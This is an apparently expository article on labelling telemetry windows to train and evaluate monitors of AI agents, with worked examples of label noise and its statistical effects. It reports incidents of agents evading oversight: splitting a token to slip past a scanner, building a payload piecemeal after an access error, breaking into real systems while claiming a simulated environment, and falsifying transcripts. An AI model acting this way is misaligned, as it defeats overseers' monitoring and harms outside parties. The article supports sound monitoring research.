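# Training monitors on activity records from AI agents that misbehave occasionally

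## Agents, telemetry windows and rare misbehaviour

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, editing files or calling web services. A monitor is a second program that reads a record of those actions and raises an alarm when the agent does harm, such as sending out a password file or attacking a computer unrelated to its task. Developers usually train a monitor much as they would train a spam filter, on past examples labelled "harmful" or "benign", but here each example is a short stretch of activity. If an agent misbehaves only occasionally, most of its activity is ordinary work even in a bad session, so it is hard to decide how to label each stretch. Many labels are therefore wrong, and the errors affect the monitor's training, its alarm threshold and its measured accuracy.

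### What an agent does and what it leaves behind

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into three parts: a large language model that does the reasoning, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that carries prompts and results between the two. The model writes a request ("run this command"), the framework runs it, and the loop adds the output to the text the model reads before its next request. Each such action is a step. A run is one complete execution of the agent on one task.

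Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, write a run as a sequence σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where each a is an action and each s is the state of the system after it. They quote a test for a bad step. Let f(σ) be 1 if the run completes its task and 0 if it fails, and let g(σ, i) be the same run with step i replaced by a normal one. Step i is anomalous if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1, meaning that the run failed but would have succeeded with a normal step i. Wang and colleagues find the test too narrow, because a run can succeed even if something went wrong along the way. This limitation matters more for harm than for ordinary errors. If an agent steals a credential and uses it to finish its task, f(σ) = 1, so no step counts as anomalous. A monitor for harm therefore has to judge steps by what they do, whether or not the task succeeds.

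An agent's telemetry is the record of its activity, and it has several layers. The framework can log every tool call with its arguments and result. Below that, the operating system can record system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Telemetry can also include the instructions, the model's replies and, where the developer exposes it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Whoever runs the model can also save its activations, the numbers inside the neural network while it computes.

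No single layer of telemetry is enough. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that is supposed to tidy up some code but reads a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it and writes a backdoor into the code instead. The tool log shows a script that ran successfully, and the system-call record shows a shell writing to a file. Honest work could produce either record. A tool log is also incomplete, since one shell command can start any number of programs that never appear in it.

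Text can show what an agent intended, or at least what it said it intended. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, took past incidents in which its models had broken into real systems and used them to test monitors that read the chain of thought. The monitors would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors' verdict followed the model's account. Anthropic also found weak evidence in activations that the model's statements did not always match its internal state.

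AgentSight shows one way to collect several layers at once without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. One such program hooks the read and write functions of the encryption library, where the traffic between agent and model is in plain text. Another tracks new processes, opened files and connections. The recorder keeps a tree of every process descended from the agent and drops events from all other processes before they leave the kernel.

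AgentSight then joins the text to the actions using three clues: whether a process descends from the agent, whether an event follows a model reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a filename, address or command in the reply reappears in the arguments of a system call. A second language model, in the role of a security analyst, reads the joined log and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

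Zheng and colleagues tried this on a staged attack. They asked a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent obeyed the instruction, read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, using a command that looked like a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score. Recording slowed three everyday coding jobs, each run three times, by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, or 2.9% on average. This overhead is low, but the sample is small. Detecting one attack also doesn't show how accurate the scores are in general or how often they would raise false alarms.

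### From windows to scores

To raise an alarm while the agent is still working, a monitor cuts the telemetry into windows, each covering a fixed length of time or a fixed number of events, and scores them one by one. Windows of 50 events would divide the 521 events of the staged attack into ten full windows and a remainder of 21. A single window could contain both the reading and the sending of the account list.

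A monitor processes a window in three steps. It first converts the window into a form it can use, such as a count of each kind of system call, a list of the files touched, or the text itself. A trained function, or a language model with suitable instructions, then maps this to a score. Finally, the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A classifier learns from examples of both harmful and benign windows, while an anomaly detector learns only what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it.

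Some monitors label whole sessions or single actions instead of windows. OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use reads each session after it has ended and assigns a category and a severity (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable models, labels both entire runs and single actions. Labelling small units shows where the harm is but leaves out context. One agent in Tarre's account met an "Access is denied" error and then built a payload in small pieces, so that no single step looked suspicious. A monitor that sees one piece per window may find nothing to flag.

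Suppose now that someone knows the truth about every window. A handful of measures then describe the situation:

- The base rate is the share of all windows that truly contain harm. It describes the agent's behaviour and has nothing to do with the monitor.
- The detection rate is the share of the harmful windows that raise an alarm.
- The false alarm rate is the share of the benign windows that raise an alarm. Its denominator is the benign windows, and readers often mistake it for the share of alarms that are false.
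- Precision is the share of alarms that are right. If a monitor raises 40 alarms and 10 of those windows contain harm, precision is 25%. Unlike the detection rate and the false alarm rate, it falls when harm gets rarer, even if the monitor stays the same.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful window scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

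AUROC is popular for comparing monitors because it needs no threshold. For the same reason, an operator cannot use it to work out how many alarms to expect in a day. All five measures also apply to whole runs, and the same monitor can score quite differently on runs than on windows.

### How often agents misbehave

Published counts of misbehaviour lie several orders of magnitude apart, to a large extent because they count different things.

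OpenAI's count is the largest from everyday work. Tarre reported that by March 2026 the company had monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation had triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most one moderate-severity alert per 20,000 runs.

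This is a rate of alerts, and the true rate of misbehaviour could be higher or lower. It could be lower because many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the agents to test them (red-teaming), though Tarre does not say how many. It could be higher because of cases the monitor missed, which OpenAI acknowledged it cannot yet measure with confidence on open-ended real traffic. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own, but this is a weak check because employees presumably report what is conspicuous. The monitor also left out less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from bespoke or local set-ups.

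AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) has a far smaller sample and a far higher rate of misbehaviour. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents built on seven models attempted a hacking exercise on simulated networks in 122 runs. AISI found 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs (8%). In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A general security monitor first detected this agent through network telemetry, which showed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, so it probably missed less than a monitor alone would have.

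It would be a mistake to apply the 8% to other settings, and AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in them. The testers had opened internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. Rates of misbehaviour also differed a great deal between models. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Misbehaviour therefore occurred in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5, one of 35 for Sol, and none of the 44 runs of the other five models.

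The ten runs were also not independent of each other, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in the open.

The 19 actions also cover more than 19 steps. OpenAI describes one action that included reusing the token, trying to get around account recovery and request limits, and registering accounts with outside providers. Most of the 19 belonged to one sustained line of activity, and a timeline from AISI's technical report, reproduced on Willison's weblog (2026), shows the worst case spanning 34.5 hours. Someone training a monitor on windows needs step counts, but AISI's summary does not give the number of steps in the 122 runs or how many of those steps were harmful.

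The measured rate of rare misbehaviour depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported six runs with unauthorised access to real systems among 141,006 reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a seventh run in a set of transcripts that this search had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then read, finding the same seven runs and nothing else as severe. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, a rate that excludes milder misbehaviour. The rate fell almost three-thousandfold between the two searches, although the count rose from six to seven, because the second search included many transcripts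 where this sort of break-in was never likely.

Misbehaviour in a looser sense is not rare. In its study of cheating, AISI defined cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope or against the rules of a test, and found that every model tried it some of the time. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. Whether an agent "misbehaves occasionally" therefore depends on the model, the task and how bad an action must be to count as misbehaviour.

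### A worked example

None of these sources gives the share of windows that contain harm, so this example uses invented round numbers. There are 1,000 runs of 100 windows each. The agent misbehaves in 100 of the runs, and the harm occupies 5 windows in each of those.

| | Runs | Windows | Harmful windows | Benign windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with misbehaviour | 100 | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
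| Runs without | 900 | 90,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 100,000 | 500 | 99,500 |

The base rate of misbehaviour is 10% for runs and 0.5% for windows. Even in the bad runs, 95% of windows are benign, so someone who knows only which runs went wrong still does not know which 500 of those runs' 10,000 windows to label as bad.

A run of 100 ten-minute windows lasts just under 17 hours, which is realistic enough for long tasks, since Anthropic's seven bad runs each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The five harmful windows per bad run are an assumption, and AISI's worst case, which involved a long campaign, may well have filled more. The 10% share of bad runs is close to what AISI saw under very permissive conditions, but it is much too high for everyday use. If one run in 20,000 were bad, which is the upper limit of OpenAI's alert rate, there would be five harmful windows in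 2 million, a base rate of 0.00025%.

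## How windows come to carry the wrong label

Reading all 100,000 windows of the worked example is impractical, so a developer labels them with a rule based on something easier to know, such as which runs went wrong or which process an attacker started. The rule may label a window harmful when it contains no harm (a false-harmful label) or benign when it does contain harm (a false-benign label). Most rules in common use make one of these errors more than the other, and a developer can usually tell which from the rule itself, without looking at the data.

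### Windows that inherit the label of their run

The simplest rule copies a run's label to all its windows. Developers often have no more detailed labels, because the public benchmarks for agent safety release only one per run, as *StepSafe* (2026) notes. That label may depend on a single event. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, a detector checks for a forbidden event after every action, and one such event makes the whole run unsafe. This is a fair way to grade a run, since an agent that works properly for 99 steps and then leaks a password has not done a safe job, but copying that grade to every window wrongly labels the windows that contain only proper steps as unsafe.

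In the worked example, inheritance labels all 10,000 windows from the bad runs harmful, and 9,500 of those labels are false-harmful. It labels all 90,000 windows from the good runs correctly, so it produces no false-benign labels as long as the run labels are right. If the developer overlooks ten of the bad runs, 50 harmful windows are also labeled benign.

Computer security researchers met this problem well before anyone monitored AI agents. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) discusses detectors that read a provenance graph, which records a computer's activity as nodes (processes, files and network connections) and edges (the events between them). It advises against labelling a whole graph as an intrusion, because a detector could then mistake a harmless part of the graph for the attacker's way in.

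One way to avoid inherited labels is to leave out the doubtful steps. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, on agents' attempts at 98 malicious and 96 benign tasks. From the malicious tasks, they kept only the steps that directly carried out the attack, which they labelled harmful, and the steps where the agent refused, which they labelled benign. They did this because they wanted the probe to recognise harmful steps, and inherited labels would have rewarded it for recognising malicious tasks. The remaining labels are more accurate, but a monitor in real use also has to score the kinds of steps they left out.

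Network researchers also use a form of inheritance. Guerra, Catania and Veas (2021), in *Datasets are not Enough*, surveyed how they label traffic and found that one of the most widely used methods is to build a controlled network, launch attacks in monitored periods and label the traffic accordingly. Researchers usually assign the labels by the time of the attack and the addresses of attacker and victim, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). Everything that passes between those machines during the attack counts as part of it, and the resulting entries are prone to mislabelling, according to the same survey.

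The best-known case is CIC-IDS2017, one of the most used collections of labelled network traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that Engelen and colleagues found systematic errors in its labels and in how it groups packets into connections, and released a corrected version, and that Lanvin and colleagues showed that such errors substantially change reported detection performance. The 2026 study still had to remove exact duplicates and connections with conflicting labels from the corrected version before using it.

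Labelling by time and address works reasonably well if the attacking machine does nothing but attack. An agent does both legitimate and harmful work from the same machine and account, sometimes within the same minute, so the address can't distinguish the two and the times would have to pick out individual events. Guerra and colleagues say an accurate label should cover only the parts of a recording that contain the behaviour of interest, which for agents requires knowing which events are harmful.

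### Windows with any harmful event, or with enough of them

When someone knows which events were harmful, the obvious rule is to label a window harmful if it contains at least one of them. *Kairos* (2023), an intrusion detector for host data (records of activity inside a computer), uses this rule to check its results on recordings from DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. In one recording, the attacker tried to manipulate the Firefox browser at 13:41 and did nothing more for almost an hour. Kairos uses 15-minute windows, so the window around 13:41 counts as an attack and the next several count as benign until the attacker resumes.

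If the event labels are complete and correct, this rule makes no errors, because it restates the definition of a harmful window. But it is very sensitive to stray errors in the event labels. Suppose each benign event independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly labeled "harmful". A benign window of 50 events then has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one mislabeled event and becoming false-harmful. For a benign window of 1,000 events, the chance is 63%.

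Window length also changes the base rate, even when the agent's actions are the same. If the developer in the worked example merges every ten windows into one, there are 10,000 windows in total. Each run of five consecutive harmful windows now falls into one or two long ones, so between 100 and 200 windows are harmful, and the base rate is 1% to 2% instead of 0.5%. If the five were far apart, the base rate could be as high as 5%.

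A long window labeled "harmful" may also consist almost entirely of ordinary work. *HSMLog* (2026), a monitor for the logs of devices that store cryptographic keys, detected fewer incidents once its windows grew beyond 20 events, because unrelated activity diluted the evidence. Windows of 10 events gave a higher detection rate than windows of 20 but covered fewer of the anomalous events.

A developer can guard against stray errors by labelling a window harmful only when harmful activity makes up a minimum share of it. In *Cyber Dynamics I*, a study of anomaly detection in network traffic, Rahman, Bandara and Shetty (2026) planned to compare minimum shares of 5%, 25% and 50% in windows of 30 seconds, 1 minute, 5 minutes and 15 minutes. They intended the 5% share to catch attacks early and the 50% share to test how well the method works when labels are ambiguous. In the 50-event window above,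 at least three event labels would have to be wrong to reach 5%, and the chance of that is about one in 50,000.

This protection comes at the price of false-benign labels on short episodes of harm. Suppose that an agent does harm for six seconds and that its activity is even, so that six seconds contain the same number of events wherever they fall. For a window that contains all six seconds, the rule gives these labels:

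| Window length | Share taken up by the harm | Label at a 5% minimum | Label at a 25% or 50% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20% | harmful | benign |
| 1 minute | 10% | harmful | benign |
| 5 minutes | 2% | benign | benign |
| 15 minutes | 0.7% | benign | benign |

Every "benign" label in the table is wrong. With a minimum of 5%, lengthening the window from one minute to five changes its label to "benign", and with a minimum of 50%, the label is "benign" at every window length in the table.

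Rahman and colleagues also start each window halfway through the previous one, so a short burst usually falls into two or three windows. A burst that straddles a boundary may leave only one second in a 30-second window. That second is 3% of the window, so the window gets the label "benign" even at the lowest minimum.

Real activity is uneven, and the share rule depends mostly on event counts. Suppose an agent normally produces two events a second. If it uses the six seconds to delete 600 files, the deletions make up just over half of the 1,188 events in a five-minute window, and the window is labeled harmful even at a 50% minimum. If it instead sends out a password file in a single request, that request is one of 60 events in a 30-second window, or 1.7%, and the window is labeled benign at every minimum. An action's damage has little to do with how many events it produces, so the share rule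 looks like a bad choice for agents unless something else catches single serious acts.

A minimum share also misses harm that is spread out over time. If one event in every 30 is harmful, the harmful share stays at about 3% however long the window is. Rahman and colleagues prove a related result, that no single window length suffices for detection, because some short bursts show up only in short windows and some gradual changes only in long ones. Their experiments do not settle which minimum share is best. The paper reports no separate results for the three shares, and it treats the 5- and 15-minute windows as secondary evidence because the numbers of harmful and benign windows were too unequal.

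### Only the incidents that somebody found

Many developers know only about the harmful incidents that a reviewer or an alert turned up, and they treat everything else as benign. If the reviewers are careful, they label few benign windows as harmful, so almost all of the errors are harmful windows labeled benign.

Suppose that reviewers of the worked example find 60% of the harmful windows and make no false accusations. They label 300 windows harmful, all correctly, and leave 200 harmful windows among the 99,700 with the label "benign". Contamination is then 0.2%, which sounds negligible, but those 200 windows are 40% of all the harm there is. Reviewers may also work by run, finding 60 of the 100 bad runs and letting all the windows in them inherit the label, which combines both kinds of error:

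| Rule | Labelled harmful | Of these, benign | Labelled benign | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every window inherits its run's label | 10,000 | 9,500 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Reviewers find 60% of the harmful windows | 300 | 0 | 99,700 | 200 |
| Reviewers find 60 bad runs, and their windows inherit the label | 6,000 | 5,700 | 94,000 | 200 |

When reviewers find 60% of the harmful windows, how easily the developer can remove the 200 they missed depends on how those windows are spread across the bad runs. If reviewers found three of the five harmful windows in every bad run, the developer can discard all runs with a known incident and keep 90,000 windows that are entirely benign. If they found every harmful window in 60 bad runs and none in the other 40, discarding the 60 runs removes none of the missed windows, and contamination rises slightly, to 0.21%.

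The missed windows are also unlikely to be a random sample of the harmful ones. Reviewers and alerts catch harm that is conspicuous or that they already know how to look for, so the harm left in windows labeled benign probably looks more like ordinary work. What they catch also depends on where they look, as with the bad run that Anthropic's first search missed.

Expert labels on public host data have the same gaps, even though DARPA staged and documented the attacks. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) checked what it describes as the most comprehensive labels for one family of DARPA recordings against the official reports of the exercises. The labels omitted several documented attack campaigns, including a phishing email with an executable attachment. A manual search confirmed 21 more malicious nodes in three recordings. This is a minimum because the study added only nodes it could verify.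 It left existing labels unchanged, so it provides no evidence about false-harmful ones.

Experts can disagree by far more than 21 nodes. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited how detectors that read provenance graphs are evaluated. For one DARPA recording with 357,173 scored nodes, one published list of attack nodes has 12,852 entries and another has 46. The same alarms from one detector had a precision of 0.944 on the long list and below 0.001 on the short one. Moon and colleagues do not say which list is right, and their comparison cannot determine this. An outsider who downloads either list would have no reason to suspect that the other exists.

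### Everything that a bad process started

If an investigator knows one malicious process, the operating system's records show what else it started. Labelling by descent marks as harmful everything that comes from the known process or from a process it started.

Golczynski and Emanuello (2021), in *End-To-End Anomaly Detection for Identifying Malicious Cyber Behavior through NLP-Based Log Embeddings*, needed labels to test a detector on a DARPA recording of several hundred Windows computers. The recording had no labels, but the hired attackers had written down their process numbers and times. Golczynski and Emanuello labelled a record malicious if it came from one of those processes or from a process that a malicious one had started. The two attacked computers they examined had roughly 9 million records each, of which they labelled about 37,000 (0.4%) malicious on one and 19,000 (0.2%) on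 the other.

The rule erred in both directions. It labeled some routine activity as harmful because that activity descended from the attackers' processes. Golczynski and Emanuello accepted these errors because they wanted to detect the attack as a whole and did not need every label to be right. The rule also missed ping sweeps, in which the attackers contacted many addresses to see which would answer. These sweeps used ordinary system utilities that the attackers' processes had not started directly, so the researchers had to search for them separately.

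Labelling by descent is less useful for agents than for human intruders because every program an agent runs descends from the agent's own process. Starting from that process therefore gives the same labels as inheritance, including the 9,500 false-harmful labels in the worked example. Starting from the first harmful command is better, but if the agent keeps one shell open for the whole run, all later commands in that shell, harmless and harmful, have the same parent, so descent can't distinguish them.

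A labeling method can also copy labels between similar records. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) groups the nodes of a provenance graph into sets and marks a set malicious if at least one of its nodes is. It gives each new set the label of an earlier set with similar features, and consults the list of known malicious nodes only if it finds no close match. If an agent uploads a stolen file the same way it uploads a finished program, the method could copy the label "benign" to the theft without checking the list.

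### Harm that arrives after the agent has gone

All of these rules assume that the harmful event and the agent's action are in the same place, or at least close together in time. AgentSight relies on this assumption when it matches replies to system events by time. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where such matching fails. An agent writes a script and adds it to the computer's recurring jobs. An hour later, when the agent may no longer be running, the system's scheduler starts the script, which gives an attacker remote control of the machine.

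A labeller who starts from the suspicious connection and marks the windows around it will mark a period in which the agent did nothing, while the window in which the agent edited the timetable keeps the label "benign". Tracing descent from the agent does not help, because the scheduler does not descend from it. The edit is also not harmful in itself, since many legitimate jobs run every hour. Bao and colleagues point out that one can only judge the edit against the request that prompted it.

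The recorder tracks cause and effect through identifiers attached to files and network sockets. It gives each exchange between the agent and the language model an identifier. When the agent's process writes a file, the recorder attaches the identifier to the file, and any process that later opens or runs the file picks it up. The identifier does not indicate whether anything is harmful, but once somebody has judged an exchange harmful, it can be used to trace the events that followed from that exchange.

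In a test of the timetable case, AgentLoupe traced the remote connection back to the exchange in which the agent had written the script. In another test, an agent left an instruction in a file during one run, and an agent in a later, independent run read and followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two runs. Because the cause was in one run and the effect in another, a scheme with one label per run offers no good way to choose which run should carry the label.

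These are only two demonstrations, and Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often an identifier spreads too far, which would create false-harmful labels, or misses a link, which would leave false-benign ones. Using the identifiers slowed three everyday jobs by 4.5% to 8%, so speed is not the main obstacle.

### Harm with no single location

Sometimes nobody can identify the harmful window, even with a complete record and plenty of time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to fetch other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole string. OpenAI concludes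 that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

If no single event qualifies as harmful, the any-event rule and the share rule both label every window benign. Inheritance labels every window harmful, including hours of honest work on the problem. A labeller could mark the window in which the token becomes complete, or everything from the first fragment onwards, but either choice is a convention. In this case, the model had written in its comments and reasoning that it was getting round the scanner. A labeller would have found the place easily from that text, but might never have found it from system calls.

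A window's correct label can also depend on what the agent does later. Luo and colleagues give the example of an agent that creates an empty script or changes its permissions, which is harmless unless a later step fills the script with malicious code. The correct label for the same window could therefore differ between two runs that are identical up to that point. A monitor that sees only the window cannot tell the two runs apart, so some apparent labelling errors would remain even with a perfect labeller.

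*DreamGuard* (2026) looks for the earliest action in each unsafe run that would cause concrete harm. If the record does not support a reliable choice, it keeps the run's label but leaves the run out of its timing measurements, so those measurements cover only harm with a clear starting point. Finding such points requires step-by-step annotation, which has its own methods and errors.

### Labels made for another purpose

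A label can be correct for its original purpose but wrong for training a monitor. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of the notes that AI assistants save between conversations, used a language model to label each note by whether the assistant had written harmful content during the current interaction. A note counted as clean if all its harmful content came from earlier interactions.

A separate content classifier flagged 14 of the 54 notes that the judge had labelled clean, and all 14 contained the harmful content in full. The judge's labels were correct about authorship, which suited the study's purpose of tracing where content had come from, but 26% of the "clean" labels were false-benign as labels of content. The study warns against reusing them directly to train detectors. A manual audit in the same study found no errors in the judge's labels, presumably because it checked them against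 the judge's own definition. A developer who borrows labels therefore needs to know what they were defined to measure, which a good audit result does not show.

Labels based on tool names have a similar weakness. *SafetyDrift* (2026) recorded 2,947 agent steps and labelled 85% of them with fixed rules about which tool the agent used and how sensitive the file was. Such rules are easy to apply and consistent, but they cannot detect whether the agent removed the confidential parts of an email before sending it. The study acknowledges that they also sometimes overstate the risk of harmless commands.

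Finally, every labelling rule relies on the record being accurate, but a record may be false if an agent can write to it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.

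## What wrong labels do to a trained classifier and to its measured accuracy

Wrong labels affect a monitor in training, when the classifier learns from them, and again in testing, if the developer measures accuracy on windows labelled by the same rule. The overall share of wrong labels is a poor guide to either effect. In the worked example, 95% of the "harmful" labels that inheritance produces are false, but only 9.5% of all its labels are wrong. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites research that puts the usual figure for real-world datasets at roughly 5%, so the overall rate makes inheritance look only somewhat worse than normal. Reviewers who find 60% of the harmful windows get 0.2% of all labels wrong.

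### Two models of wrong labels

Researchers call label errors noise and usually describe them with one of two models. In the first, the chance of an error depends only on the window's true label. A harmful window is labeled "benign" with probability r₊, and a benign window is labeled "harmful" with probability r₋. The reviewers in the worked example miss 40% of the harmful windows and never label a benign window "harmful", so r₊ = 0.4 and r₋ = 0. Inheritance labels every harmful window correctly but mislabels 9,500 of the 99,500 benign ones, so r₊ = 0 and r₋ = 0.095.

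The second model starts from the labels. Of the windows labelled harmful, a share *a* is really benign, and of the windows labelled benign, a share *b* is really harmful (this is the contamination). Inheritance gives *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0, while the reviewers give *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.002. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, show that the first model is a special case of the second. If π is the true base rate and π′ is the share of windows labelled harmful, then

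*a* = r₋(1 − π) / π′ and *b* = r₊π / (1 − π′).

When harm is rare, even a small r₋ produces a large *a*. Inheritance flips fewer than one in ten benign labels, but there are 199 benign windows for every harmful one, so false "harmful" labels outnumber true ones 19 to 1.

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) states an assumption that both models make, which is that harmful windows look the same in both label groups, and so do benign windows. For the reviewers, the harm they missed would have to look like the harm they found, and for inheritance, ordinary work in a bad run would have to look like ordinary work in a good one. Neither is very plausible for agents, but the consequences are easiest to understand by accepting the assumption for now.

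### The ranking survives, but a fixed cut-off does not

Let *p* be the true probability that a window with certain features is harmful. Such a window can get the label "harmful" in two ways. Either it is harmful and keeps its label, with probability *p*(1 − r₊), or it is benign and its label flips, with probability (1 − *p*)r₋. The sum is the probability *q* that a sufficiently flexible classifier learns from these labels if it has enough data:

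*q* = (1 − r₊ − r₋)*p* + r₋

*q* increases linearly with *p* as long as r₊ + r₋ is less than 1, so the classifier ranks windows in the same order as it would have with correct labels.

The scores themselves change, which matters if the monitor raises an alarm above a fixed cut-off. With the reviewers' labels, *q* = 0.6*p*, so a window with an 80% chance of being harmful scores 0.48 and stays below a cut-off of 0.5. With inherited labels, *q* = 0.905*p* + 0.095, so no window scores below 0.095. An operator who sets the cut-off at 0.05 to see every window with at least a 5% chance of being harmful gets an alarm on every window.

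If the flip rates are known, the same line converts a cut-off on *p* to one on *q*. A cut-off of 0.5 on *p* becomes (1 − r₊ + r₋)/2 on *q*, which is 0.3 for the reviewers' labels. It stays at 0.5 only if the two flip rates are equal.

Menon and colleagues tested the theory by flipping training labels at random and leaving the test labels alone. On Spambase, a dataset of emails, about 40% of them spam, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.975 with correct labels. When they flipped 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones, its AUROC still averaged 0.951 over 100 trials. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the same flip rates lowered the AUROC from 0.991 to 0.988.

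These flip rates are high, but they are milder than inheritance because spam is common in Spambase. They correspond to *a* = 0.43 and *b* = 0.18. The quantity 1 − *a* − *b*, which measures how much of the signal remains, is therefore 0.39, compared with 0.05 for inheritance.

The formula for *q* also leaves out memorisation, since a large network can memorise individual labels instead of learning their probabilities. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes image models trained on data in which 40% of the labels in the affected classes had been changed to another, usually similar, class. After 40 passes through the data, the models reproduced at least 99.3% of the tracked wrong labels. A developer who used such a network to score its own training windows would get most of the wrong labels back.

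### Accuracy measured with wrong labels

Suppose the developer now tests the monitor on windows with wrong labels. AUROC compares a random window labelled harmful with a random window labelled benign. Either label may be false, so there are four kinds of pair. Let A be the true AUROC:

| Window labelled "harmful" is really | Window labelled "benign" is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
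|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | benign | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | A |
| benign | harmful | *ab* | 1 − A |
| harmful | harmful | (1 − *a*)*b* | ½ |
| benign | benign | *a*(1 − *b*) | ½ |

If both windows are of the same kind, neither is more likely to score higher, which is why the last two rows have a chance of one half. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the formula that Menon and colleagues derived:

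measured AUROC = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true AUROC + (*a* + *b*)/2

A perfect monitor scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.475 = 0.525 on the inherited labels. A monitor that guesses scores 0.500, so all monitors from useless to perfect fall within a range of 0.025. On the reviewers' labels, the perfect monitor scores 0.999, and the developer would hardly notice anything wrong.

Wrong labels affect other measures differently. The perfect monitor raises 500 alarms, all of them correct. Under the reviewers' labels, 300 of these count as correct and 200 as false, so measured precision is 60%. Under inherited labels, all 500 count as correct, but 9,500 benign windows also count as harm that the monitor missed.

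| Perfect monitor | Correct labels | Inherited labels | Reviewers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.999 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Developers will therefore miss the damage from overlooked harm if they report only AUROC, and the damage from inheritance if they report only precision.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) prove in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that wrong labels can only lower the measured AUROC of a monitor that beats chance, if the assumption about appearances holds. But measured precision can rise. Suppose an imperfect monitor in the worked example raises 250 correct alarms and 995 false ones, for a precision of 20%. Under the same assumption, about 95 of the false alarms are counted as correct because of the inherited labels, which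 raises measured precision to 28%.

Wrong labels also leave the order of two monitors by AUROC unchanged, because measured AUROC again rises in a straight line with true AUROC. A developer can therefore use mislabelled test data to choose between monitors by AUROC, if there are enough windows to detect the difference after the wrong labels have shrunk it.

This does not hold for every measure. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) simulated scoring functions of decreasing quality and compared their results on clean and noisy labels. AUROC put the functions in the same order on both sets of labels, but the logistic and exponential losses, which many training methods minimise, did not. With mean average precision, the order was almost the same.

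### Recovering the true figures from an audited sample

The formula also works in reverse. A developer who knows *a* and *b* can subtract (*a* + *b*)/2 from the measured AUROC and divide by 1 − *a* − *b*. Jain and colleagues give similar conversions for the other measures. Let D be the share of windows labelled harmful that raise an alarm, and F the share of windows labelled benign that do. Then

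true detection rate = ((1 − *b*)D − *a*F) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

true false alarm rate = ((1 − *a*)F − *b*D) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

True precision is the true detection rate times the base rate, divided by the share of all windows that raise an alarm. When the perfect monitor is scored against the reviewers' labels, D is 100% and F equals *b*, so the true false alarm rate is zero and true precision is 100%, as they should be.

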